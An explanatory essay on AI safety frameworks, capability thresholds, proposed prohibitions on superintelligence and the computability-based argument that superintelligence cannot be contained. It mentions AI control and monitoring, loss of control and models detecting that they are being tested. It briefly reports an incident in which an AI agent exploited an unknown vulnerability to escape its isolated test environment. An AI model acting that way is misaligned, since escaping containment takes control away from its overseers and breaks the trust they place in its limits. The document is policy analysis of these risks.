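# Whether any safeguards could justify developing AI beyond the highest capability thresholds

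## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the argument for a prohibition at the top

Developers of the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities that would make a system dangerous and commit to protective measures once a system has them. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from the same year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

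The three documents share a basic design. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a requirement once a system reaches it. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a system from causing severe harm. In all three, these form a safeguard ladder, in which each higher threshold requires stronger safeguards. The top rung is the highest threshold and whatever the company requires there.

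Critics of this design mostly accept its lower thresholds, but they argue that no known safeguard would be adequate for systems far above human ability. They therefore think the highest threshold should ban further development instead of requiring more safeguards. Some defenders of the design expect safeguards to improve along with the systems. Other opponents of a ban share much of the critics' concern but think that a ban would mean giving up too much, or that nobody could enforce it.

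### How a safeguard ladder works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the easiest scale to follow because it uses only two thresholds, High and Critical. It applies them to three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High would significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical would open a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

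A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If tests during development show that a new model can do this, OpenAI must keep the model under security controls that meet its High standard, and it may not release the model to outsiders until protections against misuse meet the same standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

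At the next level up, the model can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, or can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological weapon with laboratory equipment and no human help. Such a model is dangerous even if it is never released, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. It has not specified those safeguards, and its policy is to "halt further development" until it does.

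Safeguards come in three kinds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sorts the company's own into monitoring, alignment and security, and nearly the same division serves for the wider debate:

- Security limits what a system can reach and who can reach the system. It includes sealed test environments, and also locks against thieves who want to copy the model.
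- Alignment makes a system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. If it succeeds, the system does not try to cause the harm in the first place.
- Oversight means people, or tools they trust, checking and correcting what a system does. Monitoring is the largest part of it.

The three safeguards back each other up. A company that doubts its alignment training can rely on monitoring to catch bad behaviour, and on sealed environments to limit the damage when monitoring misses something. Most of the debate is about whether this arrangement would still work when the system is much more capable than the people watching it.

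Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. None of OpenAI's Critical thresholds requires that much capability. For example, a model could break into well-defended computer systems unaided and still be worse than people at many other tasks. The self-improvement threshold comes closest, because a system that can do AI research better than any human might quickly bring about much stronger systems. So when critics refer to the highest threshold, they often mean one above those that companies have written down, or they treat automated AI research as the last safe place to stop before superintelligence.

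### Conditional halts and prohibitions

OpenAI's instruction to halt is a conditional halt, a rule to stop at a threshold until the developer judges its safeguards adequate. Such rules are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting development in eight of the company policies it compares, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A prohibition forbids going further, whatever safeguards the developer has, until someone other than the developer lifts it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal, calls for a prohibition of this kind.

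A conditional halt and a prohibition are easy to confuse because both begin by stopping development. They differ in who decides whether it can resume. Under a conditional halt, the developer measures the model, determines whether it has crossed the threshold, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Under a prohibition, a body such as a legislature or an international organization makes that last judgment, and a developer that builds better safeguards is entitled at most to have its case heard.

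A company under a conditional halt expects to resume development once it has completed a list of tasks. A prohibition instead makes stopping the default, so development stays halted if nobody acts.

A prohibition also changes the burden of proof, because a developer that wants to proceed must persuade someone else. Under a conditional halt, the developer still has to make a case, but it also judges that case. OpenAI, for example, must itself conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

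As a middle option, a government could license each advanced system separately. An outside regulator would decide instead of the developer, but would have to approve any system for which the developer had good enough evidence. Neither a prohibition nor a conditional halt fixes how long development stops, since a prohibition can be temporary and a conditional halt could last for decades if the developer never satisfied itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

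### The highest thresholds in force in late 2026

Three companies' frameworks matter most here, and they are structured differently. OpenAI has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and adds tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

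Anthropic has moved away from a simple sequence of numbered safety levels. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers the company's own roadmap, its Risk Reports and outside review of those reports. Notes on the earlier safety levels are in an appendix. Four revisions later, version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

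Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, which are reserved for the threats that call for the company's most rigorous governance and mitigation (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

| Framework | Highest thresholds | What applies there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical, biology and chemistry: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological weapon from start to finish unaided | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
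| Same document | Critical, cybersecurity: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Same halt |
| Same document | Critical, self-improvement: a superhuman AI research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Same halt |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 3, loss of control: better than top experts at most complex projects, and able to evade control in ways monitoring cannot reliably detect | General rule only: no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
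| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Automation of AI research; development of novel biological and chemical weapons | Risk Reports that assess the threats, the mitigations and the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels, set by area of risk | Mitigation plans prepared in advance, and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

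The clearest gap is in OpenAI's first three rows. The company ties its halt to a Critical standard that the framework does not contain. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI writes the standard down. A separate rule then applies, under which the safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and OpenAI judges that as well. (The first version of the framework had a halt rule of its own, in different words.)

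That gap has already mattered. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity, and OpenAI itself declared the safeguards sufficient for release in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was already rewriting the framework by then, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Late in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration and said the company was still working on a way to codify its new practices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

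OpenAI gives each loss-of-control tier a description and some examples but no safeguard of its own, and it calls the tiers exploratory outside the area of self-improvement. Yet Tier 3 comes closer than any other threshold in the table to describing the kind of system the critics worry about.

### The argument for a prohibition

Critics put the case in many ways. Stripped down, it runs as follows.

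1. A system far above human ability could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. No known security, alignment or oversight measure reliably prevents this.
3. Developers cannot find adequate measures by trial and error on such a system, and they cannot show beforehand that their measures are adequate.
4. A rung that reads "proceed with adequate safeguards" leaves the judgement to a developer under competitive pressure.
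5. So the top rung should forbid going further.

The important word in the first premise is "irreversible". Societies tolerate considerable danger from new technologies because they can learn from accidents and repair the damage. The premise is that an AI disaster might leave no chance to learn. The companies are familiar with this idea. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk at all is whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

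The second premise concerns the present state of the art. Its proponents can cite OpenAI's descriptions of its own upper thresholds. The company warns that Critical self-improvement could speed up research until its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to identify and mitigate new risks, and it defines Tier 3 partly by the failure of monitoring. But in these passages OpenAI is describing a level of ability, not conceding that nobody will have better methods by the time a model reaches it.

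The third premise has two parts. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and if the first premise holds, they might not survive the first serious error with such a system. Testing in advance may not solve this, because evidence from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may realise more often than the company believes that they are being tested. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

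The fourth premise is about people and incentives. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's February policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls that company's latest revision an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats developers' restraint as an open question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

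Someone could accept several of the premises and still reject the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 support stopping for now, which a conditional halt already does on paper. Premise 4 supports taking the decision away from the developer, which a licensing regulator would do without a ban. Premise 3 supports going further than licensing, because if nobody can show in advance that safeguards are adequate, no developer could honestly qualify for a license, and a strict licensing scheme would in effect be a prohibition.

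The step from the fourth line to the fifth also depends on an unstated assumption that the danger of going ahead outweighs the downsides of a ban, including the benefits people would give up and the chance that someone less careful ignores the ban. Many who object to a prohibition dispute this assumption rather than the numbered premises.

### Four meanings of "no safeguard suffices"

The slogan that no safeguard suffices covers four claims, which call for different evidence and would justify different bans.

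The most modest claim, premise 2, is that no adequate safeguard is known. A single new safeguard could make it false, so a ban that rests on it should last only until an adequate safeguard is known. The claim is also easy to overstate, because "nobody knows that this measure is adequate" is weaker than "this measure is inadequate".

Someone may claim instead that no safeguard could be shown to work, even if a good one already exists. For example, engineers might have built a containment system that would hold a superintelligence, but have no way to find out except by switching the superintelligence on. They would need a better way to gather evidence rather than a better containment system, so a ban based on this claim should be lifted once they can get that evidence. Premise 3 combines this claim with a second one, that trial and error will not produce the safeguard either.

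The claim that no safeguard is possible is much stronger, because it concerns limits in principle. Establishing it requires a theoretical argument, since no number of failed attempts would be enough. If it is true, nobody knows of an adequate safeguard, nobody could soundly demonstrate one, and a ban on safety grounds should never be lifted. But the lack of a known or demonstrable safeguard does not show that none is possible, and evidence that today's methods fail is not evidence that all methods must. The numbered argument does not depend on impossibility, so refuting an impossibility proof would not refute that argument.

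Finally, some people hold that no safeguard would be enough, even one that worked. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners perfectly. Everyone else would then live under the owners' power, in a world that most people never agreed to enter. Better engineering cannot resolve this objection, because it concerns consent and the concentration of power. Making the system more obedient even worsens the problem by letting its owners do more with it. The numbered argument leaves this objection out. A prohibition based on it could be lifted only with public agreement, however strong the technical evidence.

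## What the proposed prohibitions forbid and when they would lift

A prohibition on superintelligence has to specify what it forbids, how to tell when someone has broken it, who may lift it, and what should persuade them to do so. Six proposals published between October 2024 and September 2026 give quite different answers. The shortest is a single sentence for the public to sign. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are long policy plans, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty. The other two are bills that legislators introduced in Washington and London.

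### A one-sentence prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

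For the prohibition to lift, scientists would have to agree that development *will* be safe, so a method that works in principle would not be enough if they expected companies to use it carelessly. Public buy-in is a separate condition, so a developer whose safeguards satisfied every expert would still have to wait for public support. That should satisfy people who object to building superintelligence without public consent, however well it behaves.

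Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the first to sign the Statement. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Statement has gathered at least 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

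The sentence they signed does not define superintelligence, but a short preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the institute's press announcement, Hardin leaves out "significantly" and defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than every person at 60% of tasks would be a superintelligence under the announcement's definition but not the preamble's.

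Russell, a signatory, described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement's conditions apply to the whole field at once, so no single company could satisfy them by doing excellent work. This differs from the licensing his description suggests, because a license goes to one developer with one system.

A government would have difficulty turning the Statement into law because nobody can test whether a system outperforms all humans until a company has trained it. If the critics are right, the danger has already begun by then. The longer proposals therefore also forbid earlier steps in development.

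### Forbidding the steps that lead there

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), individual countries pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. In Phase 1 (Stability), governments create international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not undo the national rules, and run a joint research project called GUARD. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), researchers learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can eventually have transformative AI under human control.

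Phase 0 is meant to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. This period is a measure of how strong the rules must be, not an expiry date.

Phase 0 rests on four safety conditions, each with its own means of enforcement:

- No AIs improving AIs. The rule bars an AI from "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A language model that trained itself by adjusting its own parameters would break the rule. A coding assistant that corrects typos or writes trivial functions would not.
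- No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment. Phase 0 prohibits systems with this ability, even if they never use it.
- No unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose behaviour nobody can reliably put limits on. A developer may deploy a system only after making a valid safety case for it.
- No superhuman general intelligence. Nobody has a good direct measure of general intelligence, so regulators would license models largely according to the amount of computing that goes into training them. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and be able to shut systems down.

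The regulators could stop a training run, permanently revoke a license, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI later condensed Phase 0 into a set of national policies in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which would require companies to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it at all. Most product regulation takes effect only when a product is about to reach customers, but a system that can escape from a laboratory could do its damage before then.

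By the summer of 2026, developers had already built systems that the escape condition would forbid. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) described a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. In one, an AI agent found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to get out of an isolated test environment. Narayan added that existing good security practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Someone who trusts safeguards would conclude that the developers needed better security, but under *A Narrow Path* they should not have built systems capable of escaping.

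The condition on self-improvement drew the sharpest objection. *Note 1* (2024), a short critique, accepts that the conditions on escape and unbounded systems are reasonable, and perhaps the limit on general intelligence too. But it argues that the rule against AIs improving AIs looks either too strict to implement or too weak to matter, depending on where the line falls between a "major" contribution and a minor one. Its author also raised the point in the forum thread announcing the plan. A function that tries out different settings for a training run plainly helps to improve an AI, though the critic would call it trivial. Programmers who let an assistant draft each function and then edit the draft could have written the code themselves, only more slowly, and it is hard to say how much faster the work has to go before the assistant's role becomes major. Laboratories would also have a strong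 incentive to test the rule's limits, since it restricts their main activity.

The critic also doubts that the rule adds much safety. It covers two dangers that the other conditions leave open: an accidental runaway in capability, whose likelihood is controversial, and malicious developers who use AI to work faster, whom governments could stop in better ways. The critic would prefer a cheaper plan built around control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model that tries to get around them. (The note carries a warning that its author held these views only "semi-weakly".)

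The reply to this criticism was that the rule had already been narrowed to "found systems", meaning AIs produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by hand. According to the reply, this leaves most innocuous software untouched and considerably reduces the rule's burden. Another reader asked whether ChatGPT is a found system, since its developers arrive at its parameters by optimization. Under the plan's definition, it must be. The narrower rule therefore protects ordinary software but does little for the critic's example, a programmer who uses a language model to help build the next one.

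ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British Parliament in 2026, sets a different boundary. It prohibits automated AI research only where the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This test is much clearer than "major role", but companies may find it easy to comply with, because an engineer could approve each stage without understanding much of it. The original objection, that such a rule will be either too strict or too weak, still seems fair, though this draft moves away from being too strict and towards being too weak.

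### Limiting the computing instead

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a prohibition that relies on regulators being able to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, even if they cannot measure its intelligence. They can do this because training a large model takes specialised chips that only a handful of companies make, and those companies know how many they sell. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is its executive director.

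Aguirre wants governments to stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not just superintelligence. AGI here means a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable people. Aguirre also wants more "Tool AI", meaning systems that lack one of the three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist may be extremely intelligent in its field, but it works only in that field and only when someone asks it to.

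Aguirre proposes hard caps on computing to keep developers away from the combination. The example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The training cap limits how capable a model can become. The running cap limits how fast it can operate, since even a moderately capable system could outpace its overseers if it did a year's thinking in an afternoon. A computer working constantly at the running limit would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the training limit.

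Governments could write the caps into law and build them into chips. A chip might be licensed for a certain amount of computation and stop once it has done that much, so a regulator could switch off a model by not renewing the license. The caps are fixed, unlike the movable limits OpenAI has proposed.

Below the caps, Aguirre sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have in strong form, with stricter rules for each additional one. A developer whose system is strong in all three needs approval for a safety and security plan before training starts, and then has to guarantee, among other things, that people can control the system and shut it down. Developers of such systems would also face strict liability, which means they pay for harm however careful they were. Models that exceed either computing cap fall in the next tier up, where training and deployment are forbidden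 whatever the safety plan. Of the six proposals, this one is closest to the companies' own design, in which safeguards increase with capability, but it ends in a prohibition, and its requirements just below that point are far stricter than anything the companies have adopted.

A 2025 draft agreement by MIRI's researchers forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. It also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a permitted model. The main limit is about three times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The leading models of late 2026 would all have been illegal to train, although people could keep using them.

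The agreement sets such a low cap on computing partly because any cap gets weaker with time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, so a run of the same size might be harmless one year and dangerous five years later. The agreement therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, including some work that doesn't need a large computer. No other proposal restricts scientific research this much.

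The treaty would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. Since neither would trust the other to comply, countries would have to locate their AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. The rule applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a threshold low enough to cover a small university laboratory. The drafters do not expect governments to accept the full agreement at once, so they include a staged version that builds up to it slowly from present conditions. They prefer the treaty to an AI race despite drawbacks that include lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some added risk of authoritarianism.

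### The bills of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria. The first is having mental abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans over a broad range of tasks, or being easy to modify so that it has them. The second is being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

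The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and offending companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until the agency is running and has rules and a review process. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

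Some employees of the companies concerned endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. It lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

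The British bill is longer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. Unusually, it defines superintelligence without any comparison to human intelligence, as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A highly intelligent system without that ability would therefore be legal, though a fairly unintelligent one that could reliably defeat the police might not be.

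ControlAI has defined superintelligence differently elsewhere. Its Direct Institutional Plan describes a superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal with Sobel to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, describes it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definitions probably differ because a law has to be testable in court, while a campaign has to give people something they can picture. But they also suggest that even committed supporters of a prohibition have not settled on what they want to prohibit.

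Like *A Narrow Path*, the bill goes after the precursors of superintelligence:

- Computing. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing each one gets and, where they know it, what it is for.
- Dangerous skills. The bill lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against their models getting materially better at these, such as filtering the training data.
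- Automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally pursues it commits an offence, with the same penalties as for building a superintelligence: up to life imprisonment for a person, and for a company a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

ControlAI's proposed criminal law would treat no safeguard as sufficient to justify developing a superintelligence. Under its passage on defences, a person accused of doing so intentionally could not escape conviction by showing that they had followed a voluntary code of practice or a company's own safety commitments. On a charge of recklessness, the court would have to consider any extra precautions the developer took, but only so far as they were meant to avoid creating a superintelligence. The judge could consider precautions meant to manage one only in sentencing.

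The rule would not apply abroad, so a company that trained its models entirely in the United States would commit no offence. The bill therefore also requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold at least two ministerial-level international meetings a year.

On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures on national security. The day before, Narayan had set out the government's own approach to systems whose capabilities were rising fast: "our ability to understand, secure, and control these systems must advance with them". This approach applies the logic of a safeguard ladder to national policy. The statement to Parliament listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, along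 with new security guidance.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to change his mind and back a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, counted 15 former ministers among them. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake would make similar demands in the Commons on 26 October.

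The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Backbench bills like this one wait for a Friday sitting, usually behind several others, and a single objection can block one if time runs out. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

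### Who could lift each prohibition

None of the six proposals has an expiry date. Four set rough conditions for resuming development, and the other two, both bills, are permanent.

| Proposal | What it forbids | How it draws the line | Who could lift it | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not named | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
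| A Narrow Path | Superintelligence; AIs that improve AIs, can escape or are unbounded | Dangerous abilities, safety cases, and licenses based largely on computing | Governments, through new international institutions | A science of AI that keeps it under human control; at least 20 years is the aim |
| Keep the Future Human | Training or running models above the caps | 10^27 FLOP to train, 10^20 FLOP per second to run (examples) | Governments, by international agreement | Enough scientific understanding and governing capacity to proceed safely |
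| MIRI researchers' draft agreement | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | 10^24 FLOP to train; type of research | Countries in the agreement | Ability to develop superintelligence safely, possibly after decades |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Congress | None for the ban; the pause on other advanced AI ends once an agency and its rules are in place |
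| Sobel bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Able to damage national security by defeating the state's main authorities | Parliament | None |

A legislature can repeal even a "permanent" prohibition. Parliament could undo Sobel's bill by a simple majority, for any reason, including fear that another country was getting ahead. A government that had adopted the Statement's two conditions would at least have to argue that scientists and the public agreed. So a prohibition that states conditions for lifting it may be harder to lift than one that doesn't, if people take the conditions seriously.

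The permanent bans also go further than the main argument for them justifies. Sobel told the Commons, as Out-Law reported, that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. That supports a ban only until somebody finds out how. ControlAI's draft makes the Home Secretary review the precautions against dangerous skills at least every six months, but it has no procedure for reviewing the ban itself. Supporters could answer that Parliament can always legislate again, and that a built-in procedure for lifting the ban would give companies something to lobby for. They might also think that superintelligence would be wrong even under perfect control. A permanent ban would then make sense, but they would need to argue for that view separately. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill in a personal capacity, made a more limited claim, calling a ban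 a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

The policy plans are clearer about when the prohibitions would lift but vaguer about who would decide. Aguirre wants "humanity as a whole" to make the decision deliberately, which in practice would mean governments agreeing to raise the caps. The Statement does not say who would decide that scientific consensus exists, or how anyone would measure buy-in.

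### Whether the definitions cover models already in use

If one of these rules had come into force in December 2026, would it have outlawed the AI models the public was already using?

The Sanders-Casar summary's definition of artificial superintelligence quite possibly covers models that are already public, depending on which humans a model has to match. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose systems like ChatGPT and Claude had reached parity with typical people across a wide variety of tasks, and matched experts in some fields. That is very nearly the summary's definition, and Aguirre was describing models almost two years older than those of December 2026. If "human" means a typical person, the public models of late 2026 are artificial superintelligence and the agency would have to supervise their destruction. If it means the best specialist in each field, whether they qualify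 depends on how many fields make a broad range. The phrase about easy modification broadens the definition further, because a model might qualify based on what it could do after some cheap extra training.

The sponsors can hardly have intended this. Their bill also provides for a pause on advanced AI and then a system of federal approval, which would have few advanced systems left to approve if the leading chatbots already counted as superintelligent. A court might read the definition narrowly for that reason. Cappelletti's description of the forbidden system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability" omits the word "match" and is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. Still, a criminal law with 20-year sentences should not depend on judges to read it more narrowly than it is written.

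Today's public models don't seem to meet the summary's other test, the ability to disempower humanity. OpenAI has already released a model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, and someone could misuse such a model to do a government real harm. But planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity takes much more than breaking into computers. Still, the summary counts "undermining" the US government as an example, so a determined prosecutor could argue that such a model meets the test.

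The answer is much firmer under the Statement's wording, which covers only models that outperform every human, by a significant margin, at essentially all cognitive tasks. No public model in December 2026 does so, and a model falls outside the wording if specialists still beat it at even a modest number of tasks. OpenAI's Critical rating was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement, where the threshold requires an AI research agent better than any human. The press announcement's looser version, which says "most" tasks, is a closer call, though a model would still have to outperform the best people at each of those tasks.

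The answer is less certain for Sobel's bill. A model that can break into well-defended systems might well "circumvent" the police or the intelligence services, and one such ability is enough if it could seriously damage national security. A defence lawyer would point out that people can still detect these models and switch them off. But the companies would have trouble either way, because the bill forbids automated AI research outright and counts work meant to make a model materially better at hacking as facilitating superintelligence. They might be able to keep their current models on the market, subject to emergency directions from the Home Secretary, but building the next ones in Britain in the usual way might still be a crime.

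MIRI's draft has a similar effect by simpler means. Existing models could stay in use, but training any successor on the same scale would break the 10^24 limit, so nobody would need to judge how capable the successor was.

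## Whether controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle

If no safeguard is possible, there is no need to compare safety techniques. The best-known attempt to prove that none is possible comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer. The mathematics is sound and fairly easy to follow, but people disagree about whether it applies to the systems that companies might build.

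### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints a word and exits will finish, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number will run until someone interrupts it. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell the two kinds apart in every case.

Suppose such a program, Halt, exists. Given the code of any program and an input, it always correctly returns "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes a piece of code and uses Halt to check whether that code would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if Halt returns "stops", and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". When Contrary is run on its own code, whichever answer Halt returns is wrong, so a Halt that is always right cannot exist.

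Watching the program run doesn't solve the problem. If it stops, the observer has the answer, but if it never stops, no amount of waiting will show that.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Mathematicians call this kind of problem undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting. But safety depends on what a system does, so *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that alignment falls under the theorem.

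### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into an argument about AI. They treat a superintelligence as a program that receives the state of the world as its input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, people need a control strategy that blocks the program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. That strategy needs a checker, which they call Harm. The proof that no such checker exists has four steps:

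1. Suppose that Harm exists. For every program and every input, it finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T stops. It therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
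4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T stops, and since T and I could have been anything, Harm solves the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

This covers arbitrary programs. To extend this to superintelligence, the paper also assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input and that it has at least one harmful action available. Checking it would then be as hard as checking every program, and the paper concludes that containment is "incomputable".

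Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that no procedure can always recognise a superintelligence, because being superintelligent is a property of what a program does, and Rice's theorem applies to such properties. This is a problem for anyone who uses their first result to argue for a ban. If undecidability ruled out useful safety checks, it would also rule out useful tests of whether a system falls under the Statement on Superintelligence or the Sanders-Casar bill. A cap on training computation would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the model will do.

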